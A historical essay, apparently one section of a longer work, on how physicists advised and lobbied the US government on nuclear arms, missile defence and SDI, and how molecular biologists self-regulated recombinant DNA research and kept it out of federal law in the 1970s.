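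The fund continued after Szilard died in 1964. Council for a Livable World reports that it raised $1.5 million for candidates in 2020 and has helped elect more than 400 members of Congress, though it doesn't estimate how many would have lost without its help. The 2020 total is below Szilard's lower target even before adjusting for nearly sixty years of inflation.

Choosing candidates also drew the Council towards the Democrats. It called itself non-partisan, but 12 of the 16 senators whose records it praised in its 1973 bulletin were Democrats, and it warned that losing even a few of the 16 would be a victory for the Nixon administration. It had found many of its new supporters that year by writing to the mailing list of McGovern's presidential campaign.

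Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, writes that most scientists worried from the start, in 1961, that associating with the Council would taint their standing. One Harvard biologist, soon to win a Nobel prize, stayed away from Szilard's speech there to protect his chance of becoming a president's science adviser. The fear seems to have faded, because George Kistiakowsky, who had been President Eisenhower's science adviser, became the Council's chairman in 1977. Officials were slower to accept Szilard, who had minimal influence on the Kennedy administration. The Council's technical claims are hard to test because it mostly offered political judgements. Szilard told his Harvard audience that the chances of getting through the next two years without war were "slim". The Cuban missile crisis came eleven months later, and we can't tell whether his estimate was wrong or war was avoided by luck.

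### Advice from inside the government

Physicists had much better access through official committees. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Eisenhower brought the President's Science Advisory Committee into the White House. From 1960, JASON, a group of mostly academic physicists, spent its summers on secret studies for the Defense Department. Members of both groups saw classified information and could question a weapon before the government committed to building it.

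Government science advisers had little leverage if officials ignored them, and secrecy made it hard to object. Von Hippel and Primack (1972) collected cases in which the executive branch used its advisers for political advantage while hiding much of what they had said. In *Invoking the Experts*, a chapter of their book *Advice and Dissent*, the two physicists gave an example from the argument over missile defence. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, cited a committee's report as evidence that the planned equipment would do the job. Sidney Drell, who had sat on the committee, said Foster's remarks implied recommendations that it had never made.

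An adviser in Drell's position faced the dilemma described in *Advice and Dissent*: staying might lend their name to a decision they thought was wrong, but resigning would deprive the government of their advice. According to *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, officials also tended to appoint people who shared their politics, so an adviser's presence could show agreement more than independence.

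The Science Advisory Committee lost its standing under Nixon. Former members spoke publicly against his missile-defence plan, and Richard Garwin, a physicist on the committee, testified against the supersonic airliner Nixon wanted. In December 1972 Buchsbaum (1972), an executive at Bell Laboratories, told the president's science adviser that such committees work only when their sponsor "needs and uses their advice". By that standard, he wrote, this one had probably "outlived its usefulness". Nixon abolished it early in 1973. A committee could give sound advice and still fail Buchsbaum's test if the president did not want that advice.

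JASON lasted longer, partly because it chose its own members and did not depend on one president. The Pentagon's research agency dropped the group in 2002 after JASON refused to admit people the agency had picked, but another Pentagon office took over the contract. JASON's secrecy hurt its standing among colleagues. In 1971 the Pentagon Papers revealed that JASON members had helped design an electronic barrier for the Vietnam War, and protesters denounced them on their own campuses. The protesters objected on moral grounds and did not question the quality of JASON's physics.

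The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 made secret advice to the government somewhat easier to monitor by requiring agencies to announce their committees' meetings. *Toward an Open Advisory System* counted about ten announcements a day.

### Advisers as witnesses, and an inquiry into their testimony

In March 1969 Nixon proposed Safeguard, a system of anti-missile missiles to protect America's Minuteman missile silos. The earlier plan, Sentinel, would have defended cities, and people living near the proposed sites had protested. Several former presidential science advisers opposed Safeguard, as did the physicists Hans Bethe, Wolfgang Panofsky and Herbert York. They had learned the subject through years of advising the government from the inside, and Congress gave them a public forum for that knowledge.

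The government argued that by the mid-1970s the Soviet Union might have 420 large SS-9 missiles with three warheads each, giving it 1,260 warheads to fire at 1,000 Minuteman silos. Because some missiles would fail, this force would threaten nearly every silo only if the Soviets could detect each failure and quickly fire a replacement. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician who had become a nuclear strategist, told Congress that they might do this. The opponents thought no planner would risk a surprise attack that depended on it.

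Their main argument was that Safeguard would not work even if the silos were in danger, because it relied on a few large radars that the Soviets could destroy first. Garwin later argued more generally that enough Minutemen would survive a small attack without Safeguard, while a large enough attack would overwhelm it. If the gap between those two sizes were only about 10%, the Soviets could hardly build a force that fell inside it even if they tried.

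In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on whether to stop Safeguard, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew voted against stopping it. The opponents lost, but they came close to defeating a president on a major weapon. The Army completed one site, in North Dakota, and the House voted to close it in 1975, almost as soon as it was working. The closure fits the opponents' view of the system, although a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union had already removed much of the reason to build more.

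That November Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) to examine his opponents' professional conduct. Operations research uses mathematics to analyse military and business decisions. Wohlstetter belonged to the society, but the scientists he accused did not, and they declined to take part. ORSA published its findings in September 1971. According to a newspaper column reprinted in *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation*, it found George Rathjens, a former Pentagon weapons analyst, guilty of "specific abuses of professional standards". It also criticised the physicist Steven Weinberg and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, but approved of Wohlstetter's work.

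The fullest account of the inquiry is the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), which comes from the other side. ORSA's officers and council members voted eight to five to publish the report, and two of the eight had helped write it. The minority objected that the society should not act as a court and that nobody had refereed the report. Philip Morse, ORSA's first president, threatened to leave the society. Rathjens, Weinberg and Wiesner issued a 26-page reply, covered in The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971), in which they called the report "the most outrageous performance by an American professional society" they knew of.

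The best objection was that ORSA checked the calculations of how many silos would survive an attack without further protection but did not judge whether Safeguard could protect them, which was the opponents' main point. Douglas Brooks, an analyst who liked ORSA's general guidelines for experts, made this criticism in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection of letters in the society's journal. He thought the differences in the survival figures had no real significance.

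ORSA's defenders had reasonable arguments too. Leslie Edie, its vice-president, replied that a society of statisticians may criticise bad statistics whoever produces them, and the journal's editor noted that Rathjens had listed operations analysis as one of his specialties. Howard Margolis, an analyst who otherwise thought the inquiry biased, agreed that Rathjens had at first overstated how safe the silos were. But the report omitted that Rathjens had publicly retreated from that position two months before the Senate voted.

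Donald Rumsfeld, then a counsellor to Nixon, wrote to a leading ORSA member that the society had performed "a magnificent service". He predicted that experts who testified in future would be "considerably more careful". His praise suggests that the White House valued the report as a warning to critics. Still, the critics kept some standing with Congress. Panofsky and York had testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee again in April 1971, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Panofsky and York Oppose ABM* (1971). The lasting part of ORSA's report was its advice to experts, which GAO, Congress's audit office, reprinted in a 1973 report on the Pentagon's use of models.

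### Pugwash and the Union of Concerned Scientists

Some physicists preferred organisations independent of their own government. The Pugwash Conferences, which began in Pugwash, Canada, in July 1957, brought scientists from East and West together to discuss nuclear weapons. The American industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the early meetings.

Pugwash let scientists test ideas on people who had some access to the other side's leaders, but it could not make either government act. Szilard, a regular participant, thought that only smaller and more informal meetings would be truly productive. When he tried to arrange one in 1962 and 1963, the head of the American arms-control agency barred his staff and advisers from attending, and the Soviets later withdrew. Bernstein judges that such efforts, along with Szilard's writing and lobbying, "may have contributed slightly" to a thaw in the Cold War.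 Pugwash is the hardest of these institutions to evaluate because its private conversations left few claims that anyone can check.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which staff and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded in 1969, tried to persuade the American public instead. Its largest fight over missile defence began after March 1983, when President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Physics Today reported that the Union spent $90,000 in 1985 on a campaign that included television advertisements. By then the Union had signed up about 1,000 scientists against the programme, including 54 Nobel laureates.

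The Union also went to court. Science lobbyists had helped persuade Congress to restrict tests of anti-satellite weapons unless the president certified that he was trying in good faith to negotiate the strictest possible limits. In August 1985 the Reagan administration sent Congress a certificate that amounted to saying no limits would serve the national interest. The Union and four Democratic representatives sued. According to Physics Today, a judge rejected their case on 12 September, partly because she considered it a political question. The Air Force destroyed a satellite in a test the next day.

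The Union was more successful at measuring what physicists thought. It hired a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society (APS). Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reports that they called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but that 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it. The Union published the 77% figure even though that figure did little to help its campaign. William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, was less careful when he polled the National Academy of Sciences the same spring. He opened his survey letter by saying that SDI was "doomed to failure". About a third of the members replied, 461 against the programme and 20 for it.

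The Union's technical record was good enough to attract many eminent scientists, but it was not free of errors. Gregory Canavan, a Los Alamos physicist who supported SDI, said one of its early reports wrongly concluded that neutral particle beams could not travel below an altitude of 200 to 300 kilometres. Two leading physicists who answered his other criticisms point by point did not contest this one.

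### The pledge to refuse missile-defence money

In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began to use a different kind of leverage by refusing to work on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Signers pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They said in the pledge, which the American Physical Society reproduces, that researchers who took the money would lend their institution's name to a programme "of dubious scientific validity" when it needed support in Congress. David Mermin of Cornell told Physics Today that applying for funds implied an endorsement that no disclaimer could cancel.

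By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physics professors at Illinois had signed the pledge. By 13 May 1986, the organisers counted 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students nationwide, with majorities in 59 physics departments. A pledge to give up money is a stronger signal than an ordinary petition, though signers who would never have applied for the money gave up nothing.

The campaign probably did little to slow the research. Simon Worden, an SDI official, pointed out that very little of the programme was basic research, which is what university physicists mostly do. Many engineers were also willing to work on SDI. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Staff at national laboratories could seldom choose who paid for their projects, so their separate letter to Congress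 asked only for a smaller programme.

The pledge also blurred the line between technical and political opinion. *Interface with the Public*, an American Physical Society guide to research ethics, asks whether readers would take the signatures as political sentiment or as professional opinion, and the signers plainly wanted both. Jack Ruina, a former Pentagon research chief, had opposed Safeguard and doubted SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged caution about pressing colleagues to refuse SDI money. SDI officials stayed away from an evening session on the programme at an APS meeting in April 1986. Worden said the session had looked like "an occasion to beat up on SDI".

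### The American Physical Society's study of beam weapons

The same officials cooperated with the society's technical study. In November 1983 the APS council authorised a review of directed-energy weapons, meaning lasers and particle beams that might destroy missiles in flight. The co-chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen, who had won a Nobel prize for work with lasers, and Kumar Patel, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Other members came from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories and the US Military Academy, so critics could not easily dismiss the group as campaigners.

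Two private foundations gave $200,000 each and the APS paid the rest, although Reagan's science adviser had offered to look for federal money. The group had access to secret information and wrote a report for the public. Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* describes the delay and deletions that resulted from that access. The group submitted its text in September 1986, SDI officials declared about half of it classified, and a paragraph-by-paragraph negotiation followed. The society released the report on 23 April 1987, more than a year later than it had first hoped. The government's deletions were small, but they removed details of how an attacker might defeat the weapons.

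The group compared what each weapon could already do with what missile defence would require. Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis summarise its estimates in *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*. The table shows three of them, including the later corrected figure for chemical lasers.

| Weapon | Best result by 1987 | Needed for missile defence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical laser (hydrogen or deuterium fluoride) | About 1 megawatt | About 20 megawatts | 20 times |
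| Excimer laser | 10 kilojoules per pulse | At least 100 megajoules | 10,000 times |
| Free-electron laser, 1-micron wavelength | Peak of about 1 megawatt | Peak of 100,000 megawatts or more | At least 100,000 times |

The group estimated that just learning whether such weapons could work would take a decade or more of intensive research, and it did not expect substantial deployment before 2000. It did not say they were impossible. "We don't know what 'it' is and what 'works' means," Patel told reporters, according to Physics Today. The group had left out cost, software, arms control and weapons that destroy missiles by collision.

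Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, Holmes (1987) attacked the report the day after its release. In *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, he said it drew misleading conclusions about SDI as a whole from one class of weapon. This criticism was unfair to the physicists, who had stated their study's limits, but it identified a real weakness, because SDI officials had shifted their near-term plans towards collision weapons while the physicists were still writing.

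Canavan's criticisms were more technical. *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987) records the dispute over ten of them. He was right about one important number. The report's summary had said that chemical lasers needed 100 times more power, based on a 200-kilowatt laser, but the body of the report mentioned one that exceeded a megawatt. The co-chairmen blamed changing secrecy rules for the inconsistency and corrected the factor to 20. They added that nobody could enlarge the megawatt laser much further, so a new design was needed.

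The two sides never agreed about free-electron lasers. The report required an average of 1,000 megawatts because it assumed that one ground laser would fight the whole battle, while Canavan wanted to share the work among 50 or more. SDI officials told a House committee that the single-laser assumption had no basis. Bloembergen and Patel replied that the programme's own designers had rejected using many small ground lasers. Better measurements of existing lasers could not settle the disagreement, because it was about which system to build.

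Nobody had deployed a beam defence against long-range missiles by 2000. That is consistent with the group's forecast, but the Cold War and much of the pressure to build one had also ended by then. The published numbers are better evidence, because a hostile expert forced a significant correction to only one of the main estimates and left the others in dispute. Officials also kept using the study. In *Selected Material Concerning Directed Energy Weapons*, Hammond, who ran SDI's directed-energy office, put the study first among documents he offered as a starting point for discussion. Canavan used its analysis to support some of his calculations while attacking its conclusions.

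## How did molecular biologists keep recombinant DNA research out of federal law?

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to cut DNA at chosen points with restriction enzymes, which leave "sticky" ends that join to other DNA cut the same way. They could put the joined molecule, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium, which copied the molecule every time it divided. Bacteria could then carry genes from toads, fruit flies or viruses.

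Biologists usually inserted recombinant DNA into *Escherichia coli* (E. coli), a species that also lives in the human gut, so some feared that an altered strain might escape and spread disease. They responded by writing safety rules for themselves. When members of Congress tried to replace those rules with a law in 1977, biologists organised to soften or stop it. Their task was easier than the atomic scientists' had been in 1946, because most biologists would accept having no law at all.

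### The moratorium of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning experiments that would put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into E. coli. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiments.

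The worry spread in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal summer meetings for researchers. After a talk on restriction enzymes, somebody called out that scientists could now combine any DNA. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. He met six colleagues for a day in April 1974, and four more scientists joined them in signing the resulting letter.

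The letter, published that July, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. The signers also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting.

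Nobody could enforce this moratorium, but scientists seem to have kept to it. One company that sold restriction enzymes enclosed a notice that it supplied them on the understanding that buyers would not use them for the deferred experiments (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). The closest precedent was a 1940 agreement among physicists to withhold results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb, but they had continued their experiments.

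### Asilomar and the lawyers' evening

The international meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Berg made the final choice of guests. Peterson counts 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. The journalists had agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended. Scientists from General Electric, Merck, Roche and Searle attended because the organisers expected industry to grow altered organisms in the largest quantities.

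Critics of the research had less success in getting places at the meeting. The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist who belonged to the left-wing group Science for the People. He could not come, and they turned down the younger member he suggested instead, saying they wanted senior scientists. Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore believed they had also invited Jonathan King, a critic at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but King said they had not.

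Baltimore told the participants that they would discuss the hazards of the experiments, but not biological weapons or whether anyone should do the research at all. On the third morning, Beckwith and others circulated an open letter in which they argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves. They asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a larger say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter.

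The scientists spent most of three days arguing about which experiments were dangerous, and each speciality suspected the others of wanting to restrict its work. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the moratorium. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, suggested that laboratories breed bacteria too feeble to survive outside them, so that scientists could do more experiments safely.

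On the third evening a panel of lawyers changed the mood. Alexander Capron told the scientists that the public would insist on having a say, and that "the public" meant government and the law. Roger Dworkin explained that people injured by an experiment could sue for negligence or under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. He added that the Secretary of Labor might end up with final authority over their research, because a laboratory is a workplace. Fredrickson writes that the audience "stiffened their resolve to close ranks", and the organisers stayed up that night drafting a statement.

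Berg hoped to get through the last morning without formal votes, but Brenner forced one, and others followed. By lunchtime only four or five people raised their hands against the statement as a whole. They included Watson and the Stanford geneticist Stanley Cohen, who protested that he couldn't support wording he hadn't seen. The lawyers had said nothing new about the hazards, so fear of outside control was probably a major reason for the agreement.

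The statement sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each level to precautions, which ranged from wearing laboratory coats to working behind airlocks. It also advised postponing the most dangerous experiments.

### Rules enforced through grants

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Detailed guidelines took another 16 months. In the summer of 1975 the committee produced a draft that many scientists thought less strict than the Asilomar agreement. Berg criticised it, 48 biologists at a Cold Spring Harbor workshop signed a protest, and the committee tightened the draft in December.

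Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH's director in mid-1975, insisted on a public hearing before he would issue any guidelines. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalls that many scientists resented the decision, and that the committee's chairman came back from the telephone with "shoulders drooping" after hearing of it.

NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They had no legal force, but a scientist who ignored them could lose NIH grants, which paid for most of this research. A company spending its own money was free to ignore them. This was self-regulation enforced through the budget of a government agency that had an interest in seeing the research succeed. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff considered that conflict of interest irreconcilable, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research,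 1975-1981*.

In The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976), a critic of the research quoted the admission in the guidelines that without experimental data the hazards could only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on".

### The Cambridge city council

That same June, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments at the second-highest level of containment. Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to ban recombinant DNA research from the city. At the council's hearings, Maxine Singer, an NIH scientist who had helped organise Asilomar, and Mark Ptashne of Harvard defended the research. King and two Harvard biologists, George Wald and Ruth Hubbard, opposed it. The council imposed a three-month moratorium, later extended it by four months, and had the city manager appoint a citizens' board to investigate.

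The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board included a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, an engineer, a businessman and a homemaker, and none of its members worked in the field. After hearing 75 hours of testimony, it unanimously recommended in January 1977 that the research be allowed to go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra requirements such as checking whether altered organisms had escaped. The city council enacted nearly all of these recommendations in February.

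Accounts differ on how much stricter the board's conditions were than NIH's. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, an article for Science for the People's magazine, call them significantly stricter, while The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* calls them "only slightly more stringent". Either way, Harvard could do its experiments, and people with no training in molecular biology had reached a decision that both sides could accept.

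The seven months of delay alarmed many biologists more than the verdict reassured them. According to Chira's Harvard Crimson article *Red Tape and DNA*, workers in one Harvard laboratory said that without the ban they could have pursued a discovery that University of California researchers made in the spring of 1977. Ann Arbor, San Diego and New York had also held hearings. Singer (1977) warned a colleague at the University of Washington about the tangle of rules that would follow if every locality wrote its own.

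### The Kennedy and Rogers bills

Some scientists asked for a federal law because they feared local rules. Park and Thacher report that researchers and drug companies who had fought legal controls endorsed national legislation at a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977. They wanted a single national standard that would preempt local ordinances like Cambridge's. Some members of Congress wanted a law because the guidelines did not bind industry.

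Senator Dale Bumpers and Representative Richard Ottinger introduced matching bills in February. On 1 April Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts introduced the Carter administration's bill, which required licences and inspections and provided for fines and imprisonment. The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association called it basically sound, a newspaper reported. Kennedy then rewrote it so thoroughly that scientists who might have accepted the original opposed the new version. Representative Paul Rogers of Florida sponsored a milder bill in the House. *Legislating the Laboratories*, Sullivan's New York Times article, compared the two bills that summer.

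| | Kennedy's revised bill (Senate) | Rogers's bill (House) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new 11-member commission, including six people who had never worked in biological research | The Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, advised by a 17-member committee |
| Inspection | Federal inspectors | Local biohazard committees could do it |
| Stricter local rules | Allowed | Allowed only if necessary to protect health or the environment |

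Fredrickson counted 12 such bills in the Congress of 1977 and 1978, and the National Library of Medicine counts at least 12 from 1976 to 1979. Others have counted as many as 16, perhaps because they included more years or treated matching House and Senate bills differently.

The bills would hardly have changed the safety standards. Burke Zimmerman, a House aide who worked on the legislation, wrote in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that nobody had disagreed about using the NIH guidelines. The argument was about who would enforce them and who could change them. Under Kennedy's bill, biologists would have lost control of both to a commission on which they were a minority.

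### How the scientists lobbied

Fredrickson helped to rouse the molecular biologists. On 23 February 1977 he invited leading scientists to NIH and had them read passages from the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. He writes that the hostile forum at the Academy two weeks later removed "the last traces of their indifference".

The American Society for Microbiology did much of the organising. Its recent president, Harlyn Halvorson of Brandeis University, found that many scientific societies had no national office, which made it slow to reach their members. He nevertheless brought together what he called "an amazing coalition" of more than two dozen groups, including the Genetics Society of America and the Association of American Medical Colleges. Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* (The Chronicle of Higher Education, August 1977) that the groups agreed the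 health secretary should regulate the research and have the power to change standards as knowledge grew. They also agreed that local committees with plenty of researchers on them should do much of the supervision.

The coalition had therefore agreed to some regulation and could tell Congress which bill it preferred. Halvorson said that the House subcommittee's version met most of the principles. He objected that Kennedy's commission would be an expensive bureaucracy, and that the Senate bill would give "too much authority to lay people" even on local committees. He and other scientists met Kennedy but thought they had achieved little. Delay helped them more, because Congress was about to leave for its August recess. One university lobbyist hoped that the bill would "fester awhile".

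Individual researchers also joined this campaign. At the 1977 Gordon Conference on nucleic acids, part of the series where scientists had raised the alarm four years earlier, 137 scientists signed a letter to Congress opposing the proposed legislation and saying that the early warnings, including their own, had exaggerated the hazards. At a second Gordon meeting, 140 of 164 biologists signed a protest calling the proposed rules unprecedented "prior restraints". The signatures show that most researchers in the field opposed the bills, but they are weak evidence that the research was safe, because the signers had careers at stake and many had little training in infectious disease.

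Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama was a more persuasive convert. In 1974 he sent hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions than Berg's group proposed. He then led the work on a crippled strain of E. coli that could multiply only in special laboratory conditions, and in the process came to regard experiments with the usual laboratory strain, K-12, as harmless. By June 1977 he was criticising how the bills in Congress defined recombinant DNA (Curtiss, 1977).

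Some of the rhetoric against the bills was exaggerated. Opponents compared them to the Soviet Union's suppression of genetics under Trofim Lysenko, and Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, warned that strict control of scientists had helped establish totalitarian states. Sullivan doubted the comparison with Lysenko because Congress was trying to decide what was safe, not dictating scientific truth as the Soviet government had.

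Harvard concentrated on preemption. It and two other universities formed a loose group called Friends of DNA, which sent a monthly newsletter to about 75 universities and hired Nan Nixon, who later registered as a lobbyist. Chira reports in *Playing to Win* that when an amendment weakened the preemption clause in Rogers's bill, Harvard withdrew its support. Harley Staggers, chairman of the full House committee, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Congressional staff found mistakes in it, but Rogers produced another version that restored the clause. Chira quotes a congressional aide who called the House bill of March 1978 "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form".

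Few technical groups have had as much influence over the wording of a bill as Harvard did, but its lobbying, which staff members called arrogant and aggressive, annoyed people it needed. Kennedy still supported local control. Cambridge's citizens' board had behaved sensibly, which weakened the case for overruling it, and a White House official said that the administration would hate to override the city's "liveable compromise".

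The critics also lobbied, through the Coalition for Responsible Genetic Research, which had more than 500 members and used money from Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club to keep a lobbyist, Pamela Lippe, in Washington. But fewer institutions backed them than backed the universities, and they needed Congress to pass a law, while the universities only needed to delay one.

### Falmouth and the Cohen-Chang experiment

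In June 1977 about 50 scientists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about K-12. They heard about tests on human volunteers suggesting that the strain could not establish itself outside the laboratory. Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts University told Fredrickson in July that they had agreed unanimously that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. Fredrickson later admitted that the people who wrote the guidelines should have consulted experts on infection earlier, because those experts already knew how unlikely such a change was.

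Lobbyists used Gorbach's statement to support broader claims than he had made. Peterson notes that even scientists who accepted that K-12 would soon die outside the laboratory worried that it might first pass its new genes to hardier strains. Some Falmouth participants complained afterwards that the meeting had reached no agreement on that danger. An organism can also make a technician ill without causing an epidemic. Yet by that summer, according to Sullivan, some of the scientists who had first raised the alarm believed the research could be done "in absolute safety".

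Cohen made a second argument in September. He and his Stanford colleague Shing Chang had shown that a restriction enzyme could cut and rejoin DNA inside living E. coli, and that the cells could join mouse DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA. Cohen told Fredrickson that recombinant molecules made in the laboratory were just selected examples of a natural process, which would mean Congress was proposing to license something bacteria had always done.

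The experiment showed that bacteria can make such molecules without a scientist joining the pieces first, but not how often this happens in nature. Critics objected that the conditions were artificial, because Cohen and Chang had chemically treated the cells to make them take up the foreign DNA, then picked out the few that contained the joined molecules. Even a combination that can occur naturally could be harmful. Officials in Washington learned of the result before it was published in November, so Congress heard Cohen's interpretation before most scientists could examine the data.

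King complained that NIH still had no programme to measure the danger directly. A lawsuit in May 1977 had sought to block one important test, which would look for infection in mice exposed to bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus. The court refused to block the test in March 1978, but by then much of the enthusiasm for legislation had gone.

### Why Congress passed nothing

Kennedy withdrew his support for his own committee's bill in late September 1977, saying that the scientific evidence had changed. Biologists then nearly revived the case for legislation. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had cloned the gene for rat insulin with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with another plasmid, but NIH learned of the violation only when a journalist called. At a hearing in November, Senator Adlai Stevenson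 III told the scientists that if legislation followed, they would have brought it on their colleagues.

No federal law passed, partly because its supporters could not agree on whether it should preempt state and local rules. Universities lobbied for preemption and environmental groups against it, and Kennedy disagreed with the House. Zimmerman also attributed the failure to the many amendments on small procedural points. He thought that many scientists had opposed the 1977 bills because they misunderstood administrative law, though their concern about who would sit on Kennedy's commission was well founded.

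Early in 1978 Zimmerman circulated a simpler bill that would have applied the guidelines to everyone for two years, with a $5,000 civil penalty. Fredrickson, NIH's director, personally endorsed it. A House committee approved a bill that spring, but Congress ended its session without passing one. The scientists avoided a law without persuading everyone that it was unnecessary. Halvorson's coalition had accepted a mild law, Harvard wanted one with preemption, and Fredrickson had backed a temporary one. With each delay, legislators saw more evidence that the research was going ahead without accidents, and the bills seemed less urgent.

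Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, did much of what the bills had been meant to do by asking agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers to make companies follow the guidelines. Revised guidelines that took effect on 2 January 1979 exempted many experiments, lowered the precautions for others and returned responsibility to universities. In exchange, Califano insisted on a broader advisory committee. It grew to 25 members, a third from outside science, and a former congressman, Ray Thornton, became its chairman. Within about three years, NIH had handed most of the remaining supervision to local institutions.

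Critics thought the relaxation was as political as the lobbying. King told Chira that NIH was loosening the rules "without any scientific criteria whatsoever", a claim that ignored the Falmouth meeting. Lippe said that NIH wanted to soften its standards before Congress could write them into law. An NIH spokesman replied that the proposals were older than the bill then in Congress.

### Responsible self-government or a closed circle?

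LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, makes the best case for what the biologists did. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he argues that nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the danger, so it was prudent to pause and work out rules. He thinks the whole process delayed research by two or three years at most, and that scientists earned public confidence by warning of a danger before anyone had been hurt.

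Critics object that the biologists decided which question to ask about the research, as well as how to answer it. Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge board and later wrote a history of the controversy, found that scientists often defended the research by analogy and by "extravagant extrapolations from a narrow data base". The board's report said that decisions about such research should not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". Susan Wright, who had raised the issue at the University of Michigan in 1976, argues in her history *Molecular Politics* that the scientists' meetings narrowed a broad argument about hazards to the question of whether K-12 could cause an epidemic. Park and Thacher considered the eventual uses of genetic engineering a more serious threat than a laboratory accident, and asked who would profit from research that taxpayers had funded.

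The critics were right about Asilomar, where the organisers kept these questions off the agenda and controlled the guest list. Their case is weaker against the system of 1979, which had open meetings, published records and lay members. The scientists deserve only part of the credit for that, because Fredrickson opened the process against the wishes of many of them and Califano pushed for the lay members. The biologists weren't solely responsible for the narrow focus either, since the Cambridge council also confined its board to public health and safety. Still, nobody with power over the research ever had to decide what it was for, and a federal commission with a majority of outsiders might have raised that question.

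### The biologists' credibility

The biologists' technical claims mostly held up. They had presented the 1974 warning as a possibility to investigate, so the absence of a disaster does not make it false. Their later reassurance was more specific, and the National Library of Medicine reports that three decades of research did not accidentally produce a new epidemic pathogen. The claims that went beyond K-12 had less evidence behind them when Congress heard them, and they held up partly because laboratories were using weakened strains and other precautions. Berg still defended the original alarm in March 1977, telling a television interviewer that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good*.

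Officials kept consulting molecular biologists, and more willingly than they had consulted the campaigners of 1946. NIH continued to rely on its advisory committee, which later also reviewed human gene therapy experiments. Because the committee had lay members, scientists now had to convince outsiders in public. Fredrickson had feared that laymen would not follow the science, but came to think that they had calmed the political dispute. Some of Asilomar's organisers were less content, and in 1980 and 1981 they were among those who proposed abolishing the committee and making the guidelines voluntary.

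Colleagues accepted most of the technical case too. The most useful support came from specialists in infectious disease, who knew more about epidemics than the molecular biologists and had less to gain from gene splicing. King, Wald and Hubbard remained unconvinced, and they were right that scientists had tested too little. But they mainly disputed how much the evidence showed and who got to judge it. Even Science for the People's magazine did not claim that K-12 had made anyone ill.

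## What happened when biologists disagreed about dangerous research?

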